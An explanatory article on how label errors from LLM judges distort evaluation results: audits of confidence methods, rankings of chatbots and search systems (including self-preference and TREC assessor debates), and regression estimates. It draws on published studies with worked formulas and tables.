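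Ilia and Aziz stress that errors do the most harm to the most informative methods. Errors unrelated to the score also lower the best methods' results the most, so this pattern alone isn't a sign of score-related error. Luck contributes too, because the method that ranks first on 100 answers has probably been a little lucky with the human labels. It would tend to fall under almost any other set of labels, and the last method would tend to rise. But neither this attenuation nor luck should put the worst method above the best.

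Whether bad judges raised or lowered AUROC depended on the method. In three combinations, the best method was based on token probabilities, and bad judges raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.15. In eight of the other nine, they lowered the best method's AUROC by 0.11 to 0.37. The largest drop, from 0.79 to 0.42 (worse than guessing), was for a method that prompts the model to assess whether its own answer is true, tested on ambiguous questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. The bad judges included exact matching and a word-overlap score, so the pattern fits Santilli and colleagues' explanation that such labels share a bias with methods based on token probabilities.

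### Why F1 predicts the damage only coarsely

F1 combines precision, the share of answers marked right that really are right (1 − a), and recall, the share of right answers that the judge marks right. It does not take confidence into account. In the eight-answer example, a judge that marks one long right answer wrong and a judge that marks one short right answer wrong both have a precision of 1, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.86. Both would count as good, but one raises the AUROC of length to 0.63 and the other lowers it to 0.37.

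F1 also doesn't count the wrong answers a judge correctly rejects. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that marks every answer right gets an F1 of 0.75, which is also above the cutoff for a good judge. AUROC can't be computed from that judge's labels because no answer is marked wrong.

Ilia and Aziz compared each judge's F1 with how closely its ranking of the confidence methods matched the human ranking, with more weight on the top places. Judges with very low F1 generally ranked the methods poorly, but judges with nearly the same F1 could produce quite different rankings, even when that F1 was 0.8 to 0.9.

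The three best judges for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions were GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 3.1 8B itself, and ROUGE-L with a very low cutoff of 0.1. All three had similar F1, but their errors seemed to affect different confidence methods. ROUGE-L's errors did more harm to the evaluation of the confidence the model stated in words, and GPT-5.4 mini's did more harm to the evaluation of whole-answer probability. When Llama judged its own answers, the wrong answers it marked correct tended to have high length-adjusted token probabilities, which made that confidence method look better than it was. Each of these patterns rests on a small number of mislabelled answers, so the details may not hold up in a larger sample.

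### Choosing a judge for a confidence audit

On the whole, Ilia and Aziz's results support Santilli and colleagues' advice to prefer LLM judges. LLM judges were among the most accurate, and the worst distortions came from judges with very low F1, such as exact matching. An auditor with no human labels would be better off with a capable LLM than with a word-overlap score. But high agreement with people only limits the distortion, and methods that perform similarly may still be ranked in the wrong order. Using an LLM judge doesn't guarantee a higher F1 either, since ROUGE-L with the right cutoff can match one.

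Both studies tested short factual answers from fairly small models, and LLM judges can do much worse on other tasks. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on a task where models had to write text that met certain constraints, which a program could check exactly. Most of the judges ranked the confidence methods differently from the exact check. Only the largest judge models, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced rankings that correlated with the exact check's ranking. The original prompt had judges compare the text with a reference answer, even though a different text could satisfy the same constraints.

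The judge should also be a different model from any used to compute confidence. Santilli and colleagues warn that if one model does both, its judging errors would probably correlate with its confidence scores. Llama's verdicts on its own answers are a likely example. The problem is easy to miss when developers train a confidence method on a judge's labels, because the method can learn that judge's mistakes, and an audit that uses the same judge will then score the method higher for them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* avoids this by using a Qwen model to label the training data and a Llama model to label the test data. This helps less if the two judges make the same mistakes, as models from different companies often do.

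Using several judges reduces the influence of any one of them. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each judge and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04. Four judges cut it roughly in half, and there was little gain beyond about ten judges. Averaging doesn't undo attenuation, because each judge's AUROC has already shrunk towards 0.5. A majority vote on each answer would reduce the label errors themselves, but only those the judges don't share.

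Auditors should choose the judge before they see the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much developers could gain by choosing the way of labelling answers that most favors their method. One simple confidence score, which uses only the least likely token in the answer, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of tests when the labels came from the average of several LLM judges, and in 50% when the labels were chosen to favor it. For a score based on answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

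Some audits can avoid judges. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks such as matrix multiplication, where each question has a single correct output and a program can check every element. The labels contain no errors, but the results may not carry over to other kinds of questions. The benchmark's ranking of confidence methods matched the ranking on competition mathematics much better than the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

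For open-ended answers, Ilia and Aziz recommend checking the judge within each audit by computing each method's AUROC under both human and automated labels. They found that a fairly small number of human labels was enough to tell good judges from bad ones, but separating two methods whose AUROCs differ by a few hundredths would take far more than the 100 answers they had for each combination. A judge that passed the check in another study may fail with different questions, models or confidence methods.

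## Errors that favour some systems, in rankings of models and search engines

Suppose the company is choosing between two chatbots to replace its current one. The auditor has each candidate answer a set of questions, has an LLM mark every answer acceptable or unacceptable, and ranks the candidates by the share accepted. Because each candidate writes its own answers, the LLM may make more mistakes, or different ones, on one candidate's answers than on the other's. This differs from the confidence audits, where every method scored the same answers and so faced the same wrong labels.

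### Which errors average out

Let people accept 62% of the first system's answers and 60% of the second's. If b₁ and b₂ are the LLM's acceptance share minus the human share for each system, then

measured gap = true gap + (b₁ − b₂)

Two systems might score 0.62 and 0.60 with human labels. If an LLM's labels raise both scores by 0.03, the gap stays at 0.02, but if they raise only the second system's score by 0.03, it moves ahead, 0.63 to 0.62.

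Many errors are harmless because they affect both systems alike. If the LLM has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system,

measured share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share

If the LLM labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the two systems score 0.634 and 0.620. The better system is still ahead, but the gap has shrunk to 0.014, so the auditor needs more answers to detect it. The table gives the chance that the better system comes first, assuming each system answers its own random set of questions.

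| Answers per system | Human labels | LLM with the same error rates for both | LLM that adds 0.03 to the second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 58% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 74% | 32% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 98% | 7% |

In the last column, more labels make the wrong ranking more certain.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that a judge that behaves the same way for every system is enough to identify their ranking when answers have two possible scores, but not when they have three or more. Suppose people score answers 0, 1 or 2. One system always earns a 1, while the other earns a 2 on 45% of its answers and a 0 on the rest, so their averages are 1.0 and 0.9. If the LLM scores the 0s and 2s correctly but gives answers that deserve a 1 only 0.7 on average, the first system's average drops to 0.7 and it ranks below the second.

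### Why accurate judges can rank systems badly

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well 48 judges rank systems. Forty were LLM judges (ten models with four prompt formats each), and eight were reward models, trained to output a quality score. The judges scored 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions. Gera and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers.

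The best judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at τ = 0.83. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters did about as well as far larger LLMs. The judges that did best on RewardBench, which counts correct choices between individual answers, weren't always the best at ranking systems.

Gera and colleagues explain that tests on individual answers count a judge's errors but ignore how they are distributed across systems. That distribution matters a great deal when an audit ranks models by a rare behavior. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 3% of the time and another 2%. A judge catches all the harmful answers but also flags 1% of the first model's harmless answers and 3% of the second's. It labels about 98% of answers correctly, yet it reports rates of 4.0% and 4.9% and ranks the safer model as the more harmful one. A high correlation with human ratings over the pooled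 transcripts of all the models wouldn't rule out such a misranking.

Some differences between LLM judges and people don't change the ranking of systems. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This tendency, which Gera and colleagues call decisiveness, exaggerates the gaps between systems without reversing them. More decisive judges also tended to rank systems better (r = 0.55).

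A judge's bias towards a system was measured as the average difference between the system's win rates under the judge and under human votes, after correcting for the judge's decisiveness. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to produce rankings that agreed less with the human ranking (r = −0.56). Many judges also shared biases. Most overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first, while GPT-4-0613, 27th in the human ranking, had a median rank of 38 across judges. But the human votes came from different questions from those the judges saw, so part of the apparent bias may be a real difference in how well a system handled the two sets.

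### Judges that favor their own family

If an LLM gives its own answers higher scores than other models' answers, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with a regression. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, it is

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a related model) + noise

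Here δ is the judge's severity and β is how closely its scores follow human ones. *Self-bias*, γ, is how much higher the judge scores its own answers than equally good answers from unrelated models. *Family bias*, λ, is the same difference for answers from other models in the judge's family.

In one study, three trained people rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same nine models also served as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favored related models. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly, and the Llama and Mistral judges showed no bias toward related models. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between good models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-bias.

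Noise in the human ratings can inflate these estimates. If a judge's answers are better and the human ratings capture only part of the difference, the regression counts the rest as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, but they got similar estimates when they replaced the human scores with ratings from LLMs of another family.

The cause of self-preference is also in dispute. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that judges may seem to favor themselves on questions they would have answered wrongly, because a model that gets a question wrong is also a poor judge of other answers to it. They estimate that accounting for this could remove up to 89.6% of the measurement error. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no self-preference in four models revising text to meet instructions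 that can be checked. The cause matters for fixing a judge, but undeserved credit distorts a ranking just as much whether it comes from self-preference or from shared mistakes.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) took 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025, covering nine systems, and had five current LLMs judge the same pairs of answers in both orders. The middle columns of the table show how many percentage points higher or lower each company's systems scored with the LLM judge than with human voters. The last column shows how many of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner had a winner that up to 100 LLM verdicts couldn't reliably identify.

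| Judge | τ with the human ranking | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems | Pairs not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | 8 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | 1 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | 16 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | 1 of 23 |

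With nine systems there are 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means two reversed pairs, 0.67 means six, and 0.17 means 15.

A judge can favour its own company's systems for reasons other than self-preference. Flash-Lite favours Google's systems, but it favours OpenAI's almost as much, and human voters put those two companies' systems in the top four places. Flash-Lite may simply be decisive, which would explain why it ranks the systems well despite such large biases. Opus is a clearer case of self-preference. Voters ranked the three Anthropic systems last, and Opus moved one of them, Claude Opus 4, from seventh place to fourth.

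Extra verdicts from the same judge didn't solve the problem. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite recovered the human winner on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight of those pairs took 50 or more human votes. The LLMs' verdicts were therefore less noisy than single human votes. Bias was the obstacle for the other three judges.

A second judge from another company helped only when one of the two was poor. Luna was right on seven of the 14 pairs where it found a significant winner. Requiring Haiku to agree raised this to seven of eight, but left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. An auditor without human labels can't tell which case applies.

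The comparison uses a single user's vote on each pair of answers as the human label, and Han and Kim note that Opus may give correctness more weight than voters do. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may be a poor guide to its performance at normal settings.

### The top of the ranking

Search researchers have studied rankings like these for decades, mostly through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TREC gives every team the same topics and documents. Each team submits one or more *runs*, each containing one system's results for every topic, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. Those judgements determine a run's score on each topic, and runs are ranked by their average score. LLMs can now make the relevance judgements.

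*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) examined GPT-4 labels for five years of a TREC competition. The GPT-4 and human rankings had a τ between 0.80 and 0.90 on nDCG, a score that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the results, and between 0.62 and 0.85 on average precision, another common score. Agreement was weaker near the top of the rankings. A version of τ that gives more weight to the top places was between 0.49 and 0.72 on average precision, and a measure focused on the first three or four runs ranged from 0.11 to 0.52. Some runs moved more than 40 places.

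A high τ over the whole field can hide errors in ranking the best systems, because many pairs of systems are far enough apart to order easily. Suppose a judge's bias varies from system to system with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, τ will be about 0.81 even with unlimited labels (assuming normal distributions). Among leading systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.03, the same judge would have a τ of 0.50.

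*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually validate LLM judges on systems that differ more in ability than those compared during model development. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which evaluates memory systems for LLMs, checked an LLM judge against blinded human votes on 112 pairs of answers. Gaps of two points or more on the judge's ten-point scale nearly always matched the human verdict, but the paper concludes that a one-point gap shouldn't count as a real difference.

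Otero and colleagues also compared significance tests. Between 54% and 94% of the pairs of runs that didn't differ significantly under human labels did differ significantly under GPT-4's. This was partly because GPT-4 had labelled many more topics, which makes small differences easier to detect. With equal numbers of topics, the share was still between 36% and 72%.

System-specific bias can produce such results. If two systems both have a true score of 0.60 and a judge adds 0.03 to one of them, a test with about 2,000 answers per system has an even chance of showing a significant difference. The test accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's bias.

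But these figures probably overstate the harm from GPT-4's labels. The human and GPT-4 labels covered different topics, and a run can do better on one set of topics than another. Even two sets of human labels on different topics would disagree about some pairs, and Otero and colleagues don't report how many. A non-significant result under human labels also doesn't show that two runs are equally good.

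### Whether the human labels settle a pair

In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real LLM errors from cases where the human labels can't settle which of two systems is better either. They ran 11 search systems on four collections, pooled the retrieved documents, and had GPT-4.1 grade each one from 0 to 2. They then checked whether GPT-4.1's labels and the published human labels put each of the 55 pairs of systems in the same order.

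| Collection | Subject | Pairs in the same order on nDCG | Range over four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | Finance questions | 89% | 84–91% |
| Natural Questions | General questions | 91% | 80–91% |
| FinRAGBench-V | Financial documents | 89% | 87–93% |
| TREC-COVID | Biomedical research | 78% | 76–84% |

For each pair of systems in the wrong order, Nelson and colleagues computed a *bootstrap swap probability*. They drew a new set of queries at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputed every system's average from the human labels. They repeated this 10,000 times. The swap probability is the share of draws in which the system that usually loses comes out ahead. If it is above 5%, they treat the pair as undecided by the human labels. For example, if 1,000 human labels per system gave our two chatbots averages of 0.62 and 0.60, the swap probability would be about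 18%, so the pair would count as undecided.

By this test, human labels showed no clear winner in 20 of the 27 nDCG disagreements. That leaves seven clear reversals among 220 pairs, and Nelson and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's labels preserve 97% of orderings. The agreement counts imply 29 disagreements rather than 27, so one of the totals seems to be wrong.

The 97% counts every undecided pair as a success for the LLM, even though nobody knows which system in those pairs is better. The error rate among pairs that human labels do settle would be more useful, but the number of those pairs isn't reported. The bootstrap also resamples only queries, so it can't detect mistakes or gaps in the human labels. In two of the collections, humans marked only about one relevant document per query, so a system gets no credit for finding other good documents.

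One paper describes GPT-4.1's bias as approximately uniform across systems, but in its results on FiQA, GPT-4.1's labels raised one system's nDCG by 29% and another's by 74%. If those two systems had equal scores under human labels, the second would score 35% higher under GPT-4.1's. Some of this variation may be harmless, because adding the same amount to every score raises weak systems by the largest percentage without changing their order. But the bias can't be called uniform until someone compares it with the gaps between the systems' scores.

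A second LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, relabelled the whole TREC-COVID pool. It disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 27% of the labels, but the two LLMs' labels put 89% of the pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 and the human experts. The two LLMs may share errors, or the biomedical experts may apply criteria that neither LLM follows.

Nelson and colleagues then used the method at JPMorganChase to choose among 62 search configurations, using 766,350 labels that cost about $800. The top five configurations had average precision scores between 0.454 and 0.461. The labels are a good basis for choosing a configuration from the top group over one far below it, but they are little help in choosing within the group.

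### The argument over TREC's assessors

The case for replacing human assessors relies on LLM and human labels producing similar overall rankings. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) analysed 77 runs from 19 teams in a 2024 TREC competition and found that automatic labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well each run did. Giving assessors LLM help didn't bring the rankings closer to the fully manual ones, so the study found no obvious benefit from paying for that combination. The assessors were stricter than the LLM, but this doesn't affect the ranking if the difference is the same for every run.

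Two sets of labels can rank systems similarly even when many individual labels differ. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on whether cited documents supported a system's statements, and their labels matched exactly only 56% of the time. However, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites a rank correlation (τ) of around 0.8 between the rankings of runs based on GPT-4o's labels and those based on the assessors' labels.

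Opponents reply that an LLM judge that agreed with human assessors on past systems may not do so on future ones, because developers can build the judge into their products. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this could happen. Researchers show that an LLM's labels agree with those of human assessors, developers start using similar LLMs to reorder search results, and those systems then score higher because their rankings reflect similar labels. In an extreme version, if "relevant" meant "among the top 20 results from BM25", a classic keyword method, BM25 would get a perfect score.

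*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports evidence of this kind of bias. It compared search systems that use LLMs to order results with artificial "oracle" rankings whose quality the experimenters had lowered by controlled amounts. A selected group of the oracle rankings scored above all the LLM-based systems under human labels, but below them under LLM judges. However, if the experimenters built the oracle rankings from those same human labels, the human evaluation was also biased, in favour of the oracle rankings.

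Using several judges or varying the prompts offers limited protection, according to the New Hampshire article, because developers can train against whatever an evaluator uses. They can also train on old human labels, but not on judgements that people haven't made yet, so the article calls for new human judgements of the current systems in every round. It also accepts that reordering results with an LLM improves them by human standards. A judge that favours systems that do this will therefore often be right to rank them above older ones. The risk of a wrong ranking is greater among the top systems, which may all use LLMs and differ mainly in how closely they match the judge.

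Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, give reasons for and against using LLM judges. A large TREC campaign can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a weak but cheap signal may be better than none. But LLM judges may favor their own style or have memorized the test data, and many earlier validations used outdated systems.

TREC has been testing LLM judges alongside its human assessors. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which people still judged relevance, and a new task invited teams to submit their own relevance labels. In TREC Auto-Judge (2026), teams predict a score for every system in a competition, with submissions due on October 14, 2026. The judges produce their scores before the human labels are public, so the LLMs can't have memorized those labels. Auto-Judge also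 measures how well judges identify the best systems, which overall correlations can miss.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The 2024 results support using LLM labels to rank a wide range of existing systems, but they can't show that the same judge will be fair to systems built later with that judge's help.

The company choosing a chatbot likewise needs human labels for current answers from both candidates, so that the auditor can estimate the LLM's bias separately for each. If the LLM misjudges 14% of answers, as in an earlier example, it takes about 1,200 human-labelled answers from each candidate to estimate the difference in bias to within 0.03. That is too imprecise to confirm which candidate is better when the gap between them is 0.02. Combining human and LLM comparisons in one ranking can make better use of the human labels, but confirming so small a gap would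 still take a lot of them.

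## Errors that differ between groups, in prevalence gaps and regression results

Once the company has picked a chatbot, it may ask whether the chatbot does worse on medical questions than on travel questions. The auditor has an LLM flag unacceptable answers and compares the share flagged for each topic. Although the same chatbot wrote all the answers, the LLM may make more labeling mistakes on one topic than on the other.

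### How a gap appears between equal groups

The auditor is now counting unacceptable answers, so sensitivity here means the share of unacceptable answers that the LLM flags. Specificity means the share of acceptable answers that it leaves alone. The earlier formula for a chatbot's measured share, rearranged for flags, is

measured prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

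The first product gives the correct flags and the second gives the false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this classic formula to LLM judges and solves it for the true prevalence, a correction that dates from 1978.

Suppose 20% of the answers are unacceptable on both topics, but the LLM finds medical answers harder to judge:

| | Travel | Medical |
|---|---|---|
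| True prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Correct flags, as a share of all answers | 18% | 16% |
| False alarms, as a share of all answers | 4% | 12% |
| Measured prevalence | 22% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 84% |

The six-point gap comes entirely from the labels. With 1,000 answers per topic, it would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.002).

The same errors can also hide a real difference. If only 12% of the medical answers were unacceptable, the LLM would flag 22.8% of the medical answers and 22.0% of the travel answers. The auditor would see almost no difference, even though the chatbot would be much better on medical questions.

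The error in each topic's measured prevalence equals the share of items that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. At a true prevalence of 20%, each percentage point of lost specificity adds 0.8 points to the measured prevalence, and each point of lost sensitivity removes 0.2. Checking for false alarms is therefore more important than checking for misses when the label is uncommon.

### Labels that change with the writer

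LLM labels can depend on who seems to have written a text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and asked 19 LLMs yes-or-no questions about them. Eighteen of the LLMs labeled the AAVE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled the AAVE versions professional less often, by an average of 77 percentage points.

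Names had much smaller effects than dialect, and some went in the opposite direction. When two biographies differed only in the name, the LLMs judged people with Black names hireable 3 points more often than people with White names. When the cue was dialect, they judged the writer hireable 31 points less often. Törnberg points out that someone who audited hireability ratings using names alone could conclude that a model has no bias.

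People didn't label these texts, so the gaps measure how much the LLM labels depend on dialect, which isn't quite the same as error against human labels. Human raters might share some of the bias, especially about what sounds professional. The toxicity gap is harder to justify, since the two versions have identical content. A nine-point difference in false alarms would be more than enough to produce the gap between medical and travel answers.

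Prestige cues can also shift labels, by 12 to 13 points in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. If prestigious firms perform better, a study relating such labels to firm performance would partly pick up the performance gap between prestigious and other firms.

### When the label is the outcome

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one or more explanatory variables. The comparison of topics is a simple regression in which the outcome is whether the LLM flags an answer, and the explanatory variable is 1 for medical questions and 0 for travel questions. The slope is the gap between topics, so the labels in the table give a slope of 0.06 instead of 0.

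*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, sets out the general result for linear regression. With the LLM's label as the outcome,

measured slope = true slope + slope of the label error on the explanatory variable

The label error is the LLM's label minus the human reference label. A constant error leaves the regression slope unchanged, and random noise in numerical ratings only makes the slope estimate less precise.

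*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows in a short derivation that LLM labels can distort a comparison between groups even when their average error is zero. Suppose the LLM rates medical answers 0.2 points too high and travel answers 0.2 points too low, with equal numbers of each. The errors cancel in the overall average but add 0.4 points to the medical-minus-travel gap.

Yes-or-no labels behave a little differently because their errors depend on the correct label. The LLM can miss only unacceptable answers and raise false alarms only on acceptable ones. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for all answers, the slope is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, as the gap between the two candidate chatbots was. That factor is 0.85 with the travel column's figures.

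### When the label is the explanatory variable

Suppose the auditor instead asks whether an unacceptable answer makes a user more likely to stop using the chatbot. Leaving is now the outcome, and the LLM's label is the explanatory variable. The formula becomes

measured slope = k × true slope + slope of the unexplained part of the outcome on the LLM's label

Here k is the slope from a regression of the human labels on the LLM's labels. For yes-or-no labels, it is the share of flagged answers that are really unacceptable minus the same share among unflagged answers. With the travel column's figures, these shares are 82% and 3%, so k is 0.79. If an unacceptable answer really raises the chance of leaving by 30 points, the auditor would measure about 24 points. Fang and colleagues simulated this attenuation, with noise in the predictor.

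The distortion is much worse when the label is rare. If only 2% of answers are unacceptable and the LLM's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 73% of its flags are false alarms. Accuracy is still 95%, but k falls to 0.27, and the auditor would measure an effect of 8 points instead of 30. If the same labels were used as the outcome instead, they would still multiply a slope by 0.85.

The last term in the formula matters when the LLM's errors are related to other causes of leaving. If the LLM wrongly flags technical answers as unacceptable, and people who ask technical questions leave more often anyway, unacceptable answers will seem to drive users away even if they don't.

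*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) found both kinds of distortion in 448,000 comments on news sites. The labels came from Perspective, an older toxicity classifier, which was 92% accurate but too often labelled comments toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression with toxicity as an explanatory variable, the automated labels obscured a relationship between a comment's likes and identity disclosure. In another, with toxicity as the outcome, they showed a small negative effect of likes that didn't appear with human labels.

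In both regressions, the toxicity labels contained the errors, but the misleading coefficient was the one for likes. Controlling for a badly measured variable removes only part of its influence, and related variables absorb some of the rest. TeBlunthuis and colleagues use this to show that label error can make effects look larger as well as smaller, contrary to a common belief. In a linear regression with one explanatory variable, random errors can only make the effect look smaller. With several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression (the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes), even random errors can push a coefficient away from zero.

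### Accurate labels with the wrong errors

None of these formulas contains overall accuracy. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show the consequence with 10,000 simulated patients, some of whom took a new drug. Three hypothetical AI labellers read the patients' notes and mark whether each patient had an adverse reaction. The true logistic regression coefficient for the drug's effect is 1.00.

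| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in patients on the drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in patients on the drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gives the closest estimate of the drug's risk. The other two have nearly the same accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

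Egami and Shin (2026) note in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that a majority vote among several LLMs may reduce the number of wrong labels, but the remaining errors can still be related to the variables in the regression.

Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with labels from eight LLMs. The first was a randomized trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, which found an effect of 0.44 using essay scores from trained people. Scores from all eight LLMs also gave a positive and significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The LLM whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave only a modest estimate, while the highest estimate came from Gemma-3-27B, which had a correlation of 0.65.

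Some of this shortfall may be ordinary attenuation. If the effects are measured in standard deviations, as effect sizes in education usually are, noise shrinks them by making the scores more spread out. A correlation of 0.65 would then reduce an effect of 0.44 to about 0.29, even if the errors were unrelated to the programme. The differences among the LLMs are stronger evidence of a problem than the fact that all of them fell short.

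The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it links them to bad news. With labels from crowd workers, the difference was about 0.24. Some of the LLMs reproduced it, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed its sign. Gemma had come closest to the human result on the essays, but that did not predict how it would do on this task. The labellers disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items, which suggests they were using different definitions of attribution. An auditor who saw that much disagreement should settle the definition before running any regression.

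*Large Language Models* reports similar instability in financial news. Five GPT models, each with nine prompts, labelled headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral for a company. Regressions of the company's later stock returns on those labels gave effects that varied in size and direction with the model and prompt. Some of these estimates must be wrong, but there were no human labels to show which.

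### An early warning from interviews with refugees

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, October 2023) was one of the first studies to link LLM errors to characteristics of the people being studied. It used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts discussed their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. Ashwin and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 to apply 19 of the same codes, using detailed instructions and worked examples.

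The LLMs applied most codes too often, some more than others. The ratio of secular to religious aspirations was about 1.2 in the experts' labels and about 3 in GPT-3.5's. For many codes, the LLMs' errors also varied with family characteristics such as refugee status, education or the child's sex.

This changed the regression results for one code, low educational ambition. With the experts' labels, refugees expressed it significantly more often than hosts. With GPT-3.5's labels, the refugee coefficient turned negative and was no longer significant, while the coefficient for having a son went from negative and insignificant to positive and significant. A researcher using GPT-3.5 would have missed the difference between refugees and hosts and reported a difference between sons and daughters that the experts' labels didn't support.

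GPT-3.5's average accuracy was 91%, but many of the codes were rare, so a labeller that never applied them would also have been right most of the time. Small models trained on the experts' labels reached 97%, and their errors were clearly related to family characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. All three of the study's authors had helped to develop that method, and the LLMs were given machine translations of Bengali transcripts. Today's models would very likely make fewer errors, but it is still useful to regress the label errors on the characteristics that the analysis will use, as the study did.

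Checking the labels can also show that their errors don't change a conclusion. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used an LLM to trace how the English verb "consider" changed over two centuries. In its second labelling task, a check of about 1,400 examples found 12 errors, scattered over eight decades. That is too few to show that the error rate was constant over time. But correcting all 12 left the order and approximate size of the variants' shares unchanged, because the errors were so rare.

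### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*, first released in 2025. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 LLMs label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. They grouped the texts by information such as the author's sex or party, or by whether a text contained a certain keyword.

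For each hypothesis, they ran the same logistic regression with human labels and with LLM labels, and counted four kinds of error:

| Error | LLM labels compared with human labels | GPT-4o | Range over 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Significant difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26–33% |
| Type II | No significant difference where human labels show one | 32% | 32–59% |
| Type S | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 4–16% |
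| Type M | Right direction, wrong size | off by 41% on average | 41–77% |

The headline figure, the share of wrong conclusions, is 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. It adds the first three rates and divides by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. (A table of recommendations in the latest version gives 27% and 47%, probably left over from an earlier draft.)

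The Type I errors are the clearest sign of labeling errors that differ between groups. Completely random labels produced a Type I error in only 8% of cases, because random labeling errors affect both groups alike. GPT-4o's labels produced one in 26% of cases, even though they are far better than random labels.

Accuracy was again a weak predictor of wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk also had no significant relationship with agreement among human annotators. Wrong conclusions were most common when the p-value was near 0.05, but they also occurred when it was far from 0.05.

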